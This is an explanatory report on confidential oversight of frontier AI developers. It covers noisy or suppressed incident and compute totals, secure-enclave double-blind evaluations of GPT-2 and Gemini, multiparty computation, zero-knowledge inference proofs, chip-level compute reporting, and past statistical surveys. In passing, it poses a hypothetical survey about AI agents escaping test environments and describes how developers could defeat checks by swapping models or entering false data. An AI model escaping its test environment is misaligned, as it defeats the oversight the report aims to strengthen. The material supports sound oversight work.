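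If six developers had 40 incidents between them, this noise would make the total almost useless, and the published number would be negative about 7% of the time. The same noise would be only 0.7% of the total if 500 companies had 4,000 incidents. The cap of 20 also removes information, because a company with 200 incidents would count the same as one with 20.

Publishing totals repeatedly requires still more noise. If each developer could report up to 20 incidents every quarter, and the publisher wanted ε = 1 to cover the whole year, it could allow only ε = 0.25 per quarter. The standard deviation of the noise in each quarterly total would rise to about 113.

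Compute totals are at least as difficult to protect, because the noise added to them has to be large enough to hide the biggest user. Webb and colleagues describe the same problem with employment data. Disneyland Resort has about 36,000 staff in one Californian county, and noise large enough to hide its presence would make the region's statistics meaningless.

Their alternative assumes that a company's existence is public, as Disneyland's is. The publisher makes it difficult to tell the company's true figure from nearby figures. The amount of uncertainty is greater for larger companies, but smaller as a share of their size. This seems a better fit for frontier AI, since the main developers are well known.

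In a simplified version that aims only to blur differences of up to 5 incidents, Laplace noise with a scale of 5 is enough at ε = 1. The noise's standard deviation falls from 28 to 7, which makes a six-company total of 40 imprecise but usable. But the protection is weaker for larger differences. Some results could be up to 55 times more likely if a company had 20 incidents than if it had none.

The p% rule leads to a very different result for the same six developers. If they had 15, 12, 6, 4, 2 and 1 incidents, the exact total of 40 would easily pass, because the company with 12 could subtract its own figure and learn only that the largest is at most 28, which is 87% too high. The results differ because the p% rule protects against one competitor that knows only its own figure, while differential privacy protects against someone who knows every figure but one. For a count of incidents at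 six companies, the weaker protection is probably worth accepting, because the stronger one leaves little to publish.

### What rivals already know

Outsiders know a lot about AI developers' compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public disclosed compute spending of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and commitments to spend another $542 billion to $567 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power and also compete with it. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that these companies may learn about its compute needs in ways that inform their own strategies.

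This breaks the assumption that each contributor knows only its own figure. If B in the five-company example also supplied C, and so knew C's figure of 12 units, B could subtract 42 from the total instead of 30. Its upper bound for A would fall from 70, which is 40% too high, to 58, which is 16% too high.

Epoch AI estimates developers' compute from company filings, media reports, power capacity and spending, as it explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Its figures for the end of 2025 are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

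| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

If the central estimates were correct, the total would be about 6.1 million. Google DeepMind could subtract its own figure and conclude that OpenAI had at most 4.5 million, which is 161% above OpenAI's actual figure. The total would pass the p% rule at any value of p an agency would be likely to choose.

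Google DeepMind can read Epoch AI's estimates too, however. An extended version of the p% rule allows for this by assuming that the second-largest company can estimate the combined contribution of the smaller ones to within q%. The total is then unsafe if

T − x1 − x2 < (p/q) × x1

With p = 10, the five-developer total would fail the test once Google DeepMind could estimate the other three companies' combined compute to within about 6%, but the public ranges are much wider. Using the ends of those ranges, Google DeepMind could infer from the total only that OpenAI had between 0.5 and 2.5 million, which is less precise than Epoch AI's existing estimate. The five developers could have published their combined compute for 2025 without revealing much. More detailed filings would make this riskier each year, so a publisher would need to repeat the test before each release.

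Outsiders have already estimated individual companies' shares of a similar total. The chipmaker Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI used analysts' estimates and the customers' reported capital spending to estimate how much came from each. For 2025 it attributed about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. These are only estimates, but they are detailed enough to help a competitor.

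Nvidia also changed which customers its figures covered. In some quarters they covered large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta, and in a later quarter they covered the top five customers, including Meta. If Nvidia had published both figures for the same quarter, subtracting one from the other would have given Meta's share.

Outside knowledge affects each protection differently:

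| Protection | Effect of outside knowledge |
|---|---|
| Minimum number of contributors | A company whose figure outsiders know no longer helps to hide the others |
| Dominance and p% rules | Rivals can subtract estimates of other companies as well as their own figures |
| Complementary suppression | Learning one withheld figure may reveal others in the same row or column |
| Rounding and ranges | Rivals can combine the published range with their own estimate to get a narrower one |
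| Delayed release | Rivals can use growth estimates to bring an old figure up to date |
| Growth index | Knowing the total for any one year reveals it for every year |
| Differential privacy | The limit on what the published figure adds still holds |

Differential privacy is the exception because its guarantee holds regardless of what other information is available (Dwork, 2011, *The Promise of Differential Privacy*). A rival that already knew five of the six developers' incident counts would still get only a noisy estimate of the sixth, with a standard deviation of 28. But the method doesn't stop people from drawing general conclusions. If a noisy total shows that the industry's compute has tripled, rivals will reasonably guess that each developer's compute has grown a lot.

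### Questions that totals can answer

Totals are best for questions about the whole industry, such as how quickly frontier developers' combined compute is growing. They could also show how much of that compute goes to safety research, as long as no single company accounts for most of it. Each company's incident count is much easier to protect when the total covers the hundreds of companies that use AI models as well as the few that develop them, though combining the two groups could hide a change among the developers.

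A published count of yes-or-no answers can reveal individual answers when the group is small. Suppose a regulator asks five developers whether an AI agent has ever escaped a test environment, and publishes only the number that answered yes. If the number is five, everyone knows every answer. If it is four, the developer that answered no knows that the other four answered yes. The US Social Security Administration bars tables in which one cell equals the total for its row or column, to prevent much the same kind of disclosure as a count of five would cause here.

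A total cannot show which developer has the weakest security or whether a particular model is dangerous. An average can look reassuring when four developers are careful and the fifth is reckless, and publishing only the worst result discloses that developer's figure, even without naming it. Large companies matter in most business statistics because they account for much of the economy, whereas in AI safety a single developer of any size could cause most of the harm. A total that is safe to publish may therefore hide the figure a regulator most needs.

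## Trials of computing on data that stays hidden

Finding out whether a model is dangerous requires testing it, and usually both the developer and the evaluator have information to protect. The developer wants to protect its model weights. The evaluator wants to protect its questions, because a developer that has seen them could train its next model to answer them well. Some questions about weapons are also too dangerous to show to a company.

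In most tests, the evaluator sends its questions through the developer's ordinary interface, where the developer can read them, and relies on the developer's promise not to keep them. Even an honest developer can break that promise by accident. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models. The evaluator could keep its questions private if the developer handed over the model's weights, but they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

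The alternative is to bring the two secrets together inside a computer that nobody can look into.

### How a secure enclave works

A company that rents a cloud computer normally has to trust the cloud provider, which could read the computer's memory or secretly run a different program. Chipmakers designed secure enclaves to remove most of that trust. An enclave can also protect two customers from each other. A confidential test inside one goes like this:

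1. The chip seals the memory. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The machine's operator sees only scrambled data, and the chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. The chip produces an attestation. It computes a fingerprint of each layer of software in the enclave and signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Changing a single line of the software would change its fingerprint.
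3. The two sides load their secrets. Each checks the attestation for itself. The developer then sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions, over encrypted connections that only this enclave can open.
4. The enclave runs the agreed computation, using only code that both sides have approved.
5. The enclave releases the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it. It then shuts down, and its contents are gone.

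A fingerprint is useless to an evaluator who doesn't know which software it belongs to. Programmers can solve this by publishing the source code in a form that always compiles to the same program, so anyone can rebuild it and compare fingerprints. The evaluator also sends a fresh random number that must appear in the signed attestation, which stops anyone from reusing an old attestation. The software must also leave no way in or out. An administrator who could still log in remotely, for example, could change the program after the chip had signed its fingerprint.

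Code is harder to approve when it is itself a trade secret. The software that runs a model can reveal much of the model's design. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator knows the hidden code cannot leak its questions, even without learning the model's design.

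All of this depends on trusting the chipmaker, because someone could forge an attestation if the manufacturer's signing keys leaked. Researchers have also broken commercial enclaves by physically attacking the hardware. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that organised a meeting of more than 100 specialists in May 2026, says in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. The machines therefore need enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. This matters a lot for AI because the developer may own the building that houses the enclave.

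### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops free software called PySyft for studying data without seeing it, tried out the procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used public substitutes for both parties' secrets. GPT-2, a model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's confidential models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the Institute's confidential data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip.

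Each organisation also supplied a mock version of its asset, with the same format as the original but invented contents. A researcher could use the mock versions to write and debug the evaluation code. The researcher then submitted the code with rules for which inputs it could use, how it could run and who would get the output. Staff at both organisations could read the code and the rules, check the attestation, and approve or refuse the job, but they could not see each other's data. Only the researcher who had started the job received the result, and a shared log recorded every action.

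*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) puts the running time at under two hours once the model and dataset were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues report a much shorter time of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for agreeing on the computation and running it, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so the steps carried out by people took about 96% of the time.

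Neither figure helps much to predict how long a real evaluation would take, because five questions to a tiny model take an H100 almost no time and a company's lawyers will rarely all be waiting on a call. But the split between human and machine time shows that faster chips would barely have shortened the trial, and the enclave itself slows a computation by less than 5%.

The trial also left out the hardest parts of testing a frontier model. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole design, which no frontier developer would allow for its own model. Large models run on many chips at once, and the timing of traffic between them could reveal proprietary information even if every chip were sealed. Beers and Toner concluded that the basic research problems were solved and only engineering remained. This seems too optimistic, since the team that ran the trial listed leaks from larger clusters among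 the problems that still needed research.

### Testing Gemini without showing Google the questions

Two years later, Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, into an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the project in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the project as the milestone that the 2024 trial had not reached, because both sides now had real secrets to protect.

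AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, ran the first test. It used questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. The questions, which no model had ever processed, covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with secret prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

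The protection was weaker than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. Trask and colleagues found it too difficult to run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because Google's private signing keys go into each build. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

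An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't collude against them. In the 2024 trial, Microsoft was the cloud provider and owned neither the model nor the questions. In 2026 Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the attestation, so AVERI had to trust the company it was hiding its questions from. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, and it would have gained little by cheating on a pilot. But a government with classified questions would probably want a different company to host the enclave, or at least to verify the attestation. If a different company hosted it, Google would have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

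The other limitation is model size. The test ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Two terabytes of weights alone would fill the memory of 25 such chips. According to FAR.AI, the most powerful models have several terabytes of weights, and current enclaves are mostly unsuitable for running them. Trask and colleagues plan to move to clusters of chips next.

The technical report shows that a developer and an evaluator can agree to such a test and carry it out. It doesn't give the model's scores, the number of questions or the running time, so it doesn't show what the test costs. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review, much as in 2024. Developing the software has also been expensive. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on testing frontier models in enclaves. The US standards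 agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

A related idea is to publish the attestation so that people outside the test can check it. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl, Daniel Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype called Attestable Audits, which ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. Its design also lets users verify that the model they are using passed the audit. Llama's weights are public, so the trial tested the mechanism but not whether a company would be willing to use it.

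### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Companies that want only a total can use secure multiparty computation instead of an enclave. They then have to trust that the participants won't all pool what they know, rather than trust a chipmaker.

Suppose companies A, B and C had 12, 5 and 9 serious incidents last year. They want to know the total without revealing their own counts, and agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum. Each company splits its count into three shares. A picks 47 and 81 at random, then chooses 84 as its last share because 47 + 81 + 84 = 212, which ends in 12. It keeps 47 and sends 81 to B and 84 to C. B and C do the same with their counts.

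| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 47 | 81 | 84 | 12 |
| B's count | 63 | 20 | 22 | 05 |
| C's count | 38 | 94 | 77 | 09 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 48 | 95 | 83 | 26 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The three sums, 48, 95 and 83, add up to 226, which gives the correct total of 26. B has seen one of A's shares, the 81, but can't learn anything about A's count from it, because that share was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99 whatever A's count was.

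The shares protect only the inputs, so the companies would still have to protect the published total with the p% rule or added noise.

A participant can also gain by lying. If C enters 0 instead of 9, everyone else sees a total of 17, while C can add back its own 9 and learn the true figure. Nobody can catch C by looking at its shares, because shares of a false number are as random as shares of a true one. A developer would have this incentive if it wanted to know how common some failure was among its rivals while appearing to have none itself.

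Employers in Boston have used a version of this method on real data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay, but companies are reluctant to disclose payroll figures. Computer scientists at Boston University wrote software that split each figure into two random shares in the employer's own web browser. The university's server received one share, and only the Council could decrypt the other, so neither could work out an employer's figures alone. In 2016, 69 employers contributed pay data for about 112,600 people. Among them, women earned about 77 cents for every dollar that men earned. The following year, 114 employers contributed data for about 166,700 people.

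The Boston calculation was mostly addition, so participants needed only a browser. It also had far more contributors than there are frontier AI developers. MIT's SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) platform is a closer parallel. Six large companies used it in a pilot study published in 2020 to pool information about their cyber security. They encrypted their data before sending it to a central server, which did the calculations on the encrypted figures. Nobody could decrypt the results without every company's cooperation.

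The pilot measured how many of the companies had adopted each of 171 security measures. It also linked the financial losses from 49 security incidents to the measures that had failed. Companies rarely discuss such losses with each other, so the pilot is good evidence that hiding the inputs can persuade a small group of large companies to share embarrassing information. It is weaker evidence that the results protect individual companies. With only 49 incidents, many of the 171 measures may have failed very few times, so the average loss linked to a measure could expose a single company.

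Running a large AI model this way is much harder than adding up figures. Participants can add hidden numbers without communicating until the end, but they must exchange messages to multiply two of them, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces. So multiparty computation suits incident counts, losses and compute totals, while the testing of whole models has mostly moved to enclaves.

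### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

An attestation convinces only people who trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone who trusts neither the developer nor its hardware.

A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. A woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and brings them out again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row less than once in a million attempts. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which one is red.

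Proofs about AI also rely on random checks. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code calculated from the weights. The code ties the developer to those weights without revealing them. Later, the developer runs the model and produces a proof that the output came from those weights. The proof expresses the calculation as equations, which the checker tests at random points. A false calculation would almost certainly fail these tests.

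ZKAudit, which Suppakit Waiwitlikhit, Daniel Kang and colleagues published in 2024, uses zero-knowledge proofs to audit AI models. A developer publishes cryptographic commitments to its training data and weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question, such as whether the data contains a certain copyrighted image. The developer computes the answer privately and attaches another proof that it did so correctly. ZKAudit hides the data and weights but not the model's architecture. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than frontier models.

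The obstacle is the computation required. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that anyone can check a proof with little computation, but producing one takes much more. FAR.AI says producing proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model itself, though it considers real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

*Sable* (2026) describes a faster system, which took 92 seconds to prove that a 64-layer language model had correctly processed 4,096 tokens (word fragments). The first proof on a new machine took 1,530 seconds because the software had to compile. At 92 seconds each, proofs for a test of 10,000 prompts of that length would take nearly 11 days on the same equipment. That might be acceptable for an important safety test, but not for ordinary chatbot use.

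However, *Sable* hasn't yet built the zero-knowledge part. Its proofs show that a calculation was correct but may leak information about the weights, so a regulator can't use its speed to estimate how long a confidential audit would take.

Other recent figures have different gaps. *NanoZK* (2026) produces proofs of about 3.6 kilobytes for each part of a model, however large that part is, so a proof's length reveals nothing about the model's size. But it measured complete blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model, only at dimensions well below those of GPT-2, and its times for GPT-2 are projections. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers the training of models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It measured the resources needed for individual operations on artificial data and added them up, which is a reasonable way to estimate what a proof would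 require but isn't the same as proving a real training run.

Anthropic set a goal of building a prototype of "provable inference", a way to show that a model's outputs came from a specific set of weights. According to an October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the prototype now runs on the systems that serve its models. While building it, Anthropic began signing all tokens that pass between its internal systems so that it could detect any alteration. This has detected one extremely rare and harmless glitch.

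Anthropic has renamed the project "inference verification" because it thought the old name implied too narrow an approach, given that there are several ways to achieve high assurance. The update doesn't mention zero-knowledge proofs or give any costs. So far Anthropic runs this check on itself, which helps it find tampering by insiders or intruders. Outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for the result.

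But outsiders have good reason to want such a check. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest provider could quietly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. A developer could likewise replace a safe model with a less safe one.

A less demanding check is to record some of a model's inputs and outputs, run the same inputs again and compare the results. This is still difficult because an AI chip can get a slightly different result when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the model may then choose a different word. FAR.AI reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard has built a prototype that overcomes this problem. However, whoever repeats the calculation needs the model's weights, so an outside checker would have to do it in an enclave or persuade the developer to trust them with the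 weights.

### Chips that report their own use

Enclaves and proofs work only on computations that the developer has chosen to expose, but a regulator may also worry about undisclosed training runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways that chips could report how much computing a developer has done without revealing the model or the data.

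They consider building blocks such as secure meters and counters that can only go up. Suppose each chip counted its operations and signed the count. A trusted program could add up the readings from 100,000 chips and release one fact, for instance that a run had stayed below 10^26 operations. Rivals would not learn the exact figure, the length of the run or how efficiently the developer used its chips.

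The sum is meaningful only if the program has a complete list of the chips that took part. Otherwise, a developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations between two groups of chips and report 0.6 × 10^26 for each. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also want chips to verify which other chips they are connected to, which they could do by encrypting the traffic between them. Other proposed mechanisms would report a chip's location, to detect smuggling, or stop it from working without a valid licence. These go well beyond disclosure, and a company might reasonably fear that a chip that can report its location to a regulator could also reveal it to an attacker.

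*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device attached to each chip that could also run tests during training. The device could show that a developer had tested a model at regular intervals, without revealing the model to the evaluator or the test questions to the developer. An outsider could then see how a dangerous capability had developed during training, which a single test of the finished model can't show.

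Most of these are designs rather than trials. O'Gara and colleagues list open problems including resistance to tampering, protection of the chip owner's secrets, cost, and the time needed to bring new hardware into use. A government might find it easier to inspect a data centre than to replace the chips inside.

Sensors outside the chips could help sooner. A power meter can give a rough picture of what a data centre is doing, because training a model and serving one to customers draw power in different patterns. FAR.AI argues that a coarse signal has the advantage of exposing fewer trade secrets. External measurements may also be harder for a hostile state to fake than reports from chips it controls. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp have begun measuring whether power use can identify broad types of work without leaking secrets. A rough signal may reveal that a large undeclared training run has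 taken place, but not what the model can do.

### False inputs and revealing results

None of these methods ensures that a company supplies honest data. Before the GPT-2 trial, OpenMined worked with the French video platform Dailymotion to let outside researchers study its recommendations. According to Beers and Toner, the researchers wrote code using mock data, and Dailymotion then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. But they never saw the real data, so their conclusion depends on the accuracy of what Dailymotion uploaded. Beers and Toner leave it to future systems to prevent a company from deleting records before an audit or swapping the audited model for another.

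An enclave can at least record a fingerprint of the weights it tested. If a check like Anthropic's could then show outsiders that customers' answers came from weights with the same fingerprint, the swap would be much harder. A developer that updated its model every month would still need to repeat the test each time. It could also release the tested model with different instructions and filters. Blacked-out code is another risk, because limiting which operations it may use stops it from leaking the questions but not from altering the answers.

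The result can be sensitive too. AVERI's staff read Gemini's answers, which did Google little harm because the public could already use the model. If an unreleased model were skilled at hacking, its answers might be the most dangerous information in the enclave. The two sides could agree to release only a score, but the evaluator would struggle to tell whether a low score meant that the model lacked the skill, refused to use it or ran into a bug in the test. Even a bare "yes" on whether a model can help design a weapon would be useful to rivals.

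In every OpenMined deployment that Beers and Toner describe, the company that owned the model could also refuse any question. They conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to turn researchers away, and that legislators could require companies to cooperate with important research. This conclusion is fair for a dataset like Dailymotion's but premature for the largest AI models, because nobody has yet shown that an enclave can hold a model that large.

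Much of what governments want to know, such as whether managers ignored a warning or whether staff followed the company's own rules before a release, depends on documents and people's memories rather than on calculation. Participants at FAR.AI's workshop discussed having AI models analyse confidential material and release only combined findings. Such a system might search a company's incident logs for a regulator without anyone reading them, if the company handed over all the logs. It would be much less useful for interviews, where the best question often depends on the previous answer. An enclave runs only code that both sides have approved in advance, so questions that require interviews still need human assessors with access to the company's staff.

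## How statistical agencies have collected business secrets

Statistical agencies protect business secrets with law more than with cryptography. Their staff read companies' confidential figures, but the law lets them use those figures only for statistical purposes, never against the company that supplied them.

Companies answer in return for this protection, and often because they have to. A manufacturer can report a disastrous year to the census without worrying that the tax authorities or a competitor will read the form.

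The United States routinely collects confidential business data through mandatory surveys. Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that distributes census data, passed on a government notice listing three such surveys for 2026, including the Annual Integrated Economic Survey and the Annual Business Survey. No equivalent exists for AI incidents or training compute. Past collections, several of which went badly, suggest what would make one work.

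### The protections in American law

Title 13 of the United States Code bars Census Bureau staff from using a company's answers for anything but statistics, publishing figures that identify the company, or letting anyone who hasn't sworn an oath of confidentiality see its form. An employee who breaks these rules faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

Companies face much lighter penalties. Title 13 sets a fine of $500 for refusing to answer and up to $10,000 for a deliberately false answer, though general sentencing law can raise these amounts. Either sum would be too small to matter to a frontier developer, so an AI survey that relied on compulsion would need larger fines.

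Other agencies rely on the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, or CIPSEA, which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018. It applies when an agency collects data under a pledge to keep it confidential and use it only for statistics. The agency then can't use the data for regulation, law enforcement or any other decision about a particular company, and nobody can obtain it through a freedom of information request. The penalties for wrongful disclosure match those for census staff.

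CIPSEA allows disclosure if the company gives informed consent. It also lets agencies that aren't mainly statistical give the same pledge, though only statistical agencies can give outsiders access by making them legally bound agents. A body that tests AI models could therefore run a protected survey, but it would have to keep the answers from its own staff who make decisions about those models.

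An agency's confidentiality pledge has to stay accurate as other laws change. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside the US Department of Energy, revised the wording of its pledge in its *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) because the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act provided for security screening of traffic on government networks. An agency could therefore no longer promise that only its own people would handle a company's data.

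Congress can also remove the protection. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 suspended census confidentiality, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names of people of Japanese ancestry living in Washington, D.C. A company deciding what to tell a statistical agency has to consider whether the present government or a future one might remove the protection.

### Letting researchers see the originals

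Outside researchers can use published totals to answer only the questions that an agency anticipated. Governments therefore let some of them analyse individual companies' records. The United States does this in more than 30 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure rooms mostly at universities and Federal Reserve Banks.

A researcher proposes a project, passes a background check and takes the same lifelong oath as census staff, with the same penalties for breaking it. The data stay on government servers. The researcher can run calculations from an on-site terminal but can't copy the records, and officials check every table before the researcher can take it out.

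Felix Ritchie and colleagues at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed a way to assess such access in the early 2000s, which agencies in several countries now use. They called it the "five safes". Suppose a researcher wanted to use confidential incident reports to find out whether AI agents fail more often when nobody supervises them. The agency would ask:

| Test | Question about the incident study |
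|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a lawful and worthwhile use of the reports? |
| Safe people | Can the agency trust the researcher, and does the researcher know the rules? |
| Safe settings | Does the room or computer system prevent copying? |
| Safe data | How easily could someone identify a developer from the records themselves? |
| Safe outputs | Could a reader identify a developer from the finished tables? |

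An agency can be less strict on one of the tests if it is stricter on another. A data centre can supply detailed records because it tightly controls the people and the room. If the agency put the same records on a website, it would have to remove most of the detail.

The safe outputs test would be the hardest for AI. If 300 of the 400 incidents in a study came from one developer, the suppression rules for small groups would block many of the results. The researcher might learn a lot that the agency could never let anyone publish. Even so, a few vetted people could check whether a published total obscured something important and help the agency ask better questions the next year.

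EIA is writing its own rules for this kind of access. Its *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* sets out a second round of consultation on the security agreements that outsiders would sign before using EIA's confidential data. The first round, which opened in December 2025, drew no comments.

### When regulators wanted the same papers

The most serious challenge to the census bargain came from another government agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In the 1950s the FTC was investigating acquisitions by the St. Regis Paper Company and demanded, among other things, the copies of census forms that the company had kept. St. Regis refused because the government had told it that the forms were confidential.

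In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for the government. The majority read the census law as a restriction on the Census Bureau and its staff. The Bureau had kept its own copy secret, and the law did not protect the company's copy. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the government was using a technicality to escape its promise.

The majority's reading was defensible, but it gave every company a reason to answer the census vaguely or destroy its copies. Congress responded in 1962 by making retained copies of census reports immune from legal process and barring their use as evidence without the company's consent.

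The 1962 amendment protects a company's census form but not the facts reported on it. The FTC can still demand the company's sales records, even if the company used them to fill in the form. Statistical confidentiality therefore stops regulators from getting a company's data through the statistical agency, but regulators with their own investigative powers can still use them.

In the 1970s the FTC tried collecting statistics itself. Large manufacturers had diversified into many industries but published profits only for the company as a whole, so nobody could tell which industries were unusually profitable. For its Line of Business survey, the FTC ordered about 450 of the largest manufacturers to report sales, costs, profits, advertising and research spending separately for each line of business.

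Many of the companies went to court, arguing that the FTC's survey was expensive, that splitting shared costs between products would produce meaningless numbers, and that their figures might leak. The FTC could use individual reports only for statistics, but the companies were still giving their most detailed accounts to the agency that prosecuted them. Even if the FTC obeyed this restriction, its lawyers could use industry averages to decide which industry to investigate next.

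A federal appeals court upheld the survey in 1978, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But the FTC stopped collecting data after the 1977 figures, and it didn't publish its report on the 1974 data until 1981. Economists still found the data useful. David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer, for example, used it to show that businesses tended to become less profitable after another company bought them.

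A seven-year delay was tolerable for the study of mergers, but in AI it would make the results almost useless to a regulator. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled during 2025. Developers could therefore defeat a survey by prolonging a lawsuit over it, even if they eventually lost.

### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

EIA's attempt to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024 failed in about five weeks. Miners run thousands of computers to verify transactions and, like AI data centres, use a lot of electricity. EIA wanted to know how much they were using and where.

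New government surveys normally need months of public consultation. EIA's *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), a letter of 24 January to the White House budget office, asked to skip it. The price of Bitcoin had risen by about 50% in three months, which encouraged more mining, and a cold snap was straining the electricity grid. EIA argued that waiting was likely to cause public harm, but admitted that it couldn't quantify the likelihood. The budget office approved the request two days later. The survey required 82 companies to report monthly for up to six months.

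The companies got very little confidentiality in return. In its *Supporting Statement*, EIA promised to protect only contact details and electricity bills, and only to the extent that they were exempt from freedom of information law. EIA could pass the rest to other agencies, Congress or a court, for purposes including regulation and law enforcement. It planned to publish mostly totals, but said it might release the energy use and location of individual facilities where mining was highly concentrated. EIA also wrote that it didn't expect any of its questions to be sensitive.

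CIPSEA would have ruled out most of this. EIA had used CIPSEA pledges for other surveys but chose not to offer one here. According to the same document, the Federal Energy Administration Act requires EIA to give company-level data to other federal agencies that request it for official use. Without a CIPSEA pledge, miners had no reason to think that EIA would not share their answers.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued on 22 February, the day before the first reports were due. They said the survey would cost them money they could never recover, expose them to prosecution if they refused to respond, and risk disclosing sensitive business strategy. A judge halted the survey the next day.

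In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), the judge mentioned the fear that business secrets would be disclosed but relied on the cost of compliance and the threat of enforcement. EIA had estimated that each report would take 30 minutes. The plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours, and the judge called EIA's estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". The judge also thought the facts fell far short of an emergency.

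EIA's administrator had tried to prevent the order by promising not to enforce the survey for a month and not to share any answers. The judge wasn't satisfied, partly because nobody could enforce the promise if the administrator changed his mind. AI developers would probably object to an official's assurance about their secrets for the same reason.

EIA withdrew the survey on 26 February. Under the *Notice of Agreement* (2024), which the parties signed on 1 March, EIA promised to destroy every answer it had received, keep the answers confidential until then, and hold a 60-day consultation on any replacement. The government paid the plaintiffs $2,199.45 for their legal costs. Neither side admitted wrongdoing, and the plaintiffs kept the right to challenge a future survey.

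EIA lost the chance to improve on a very rough estimate. According to its *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), mining probably used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity.

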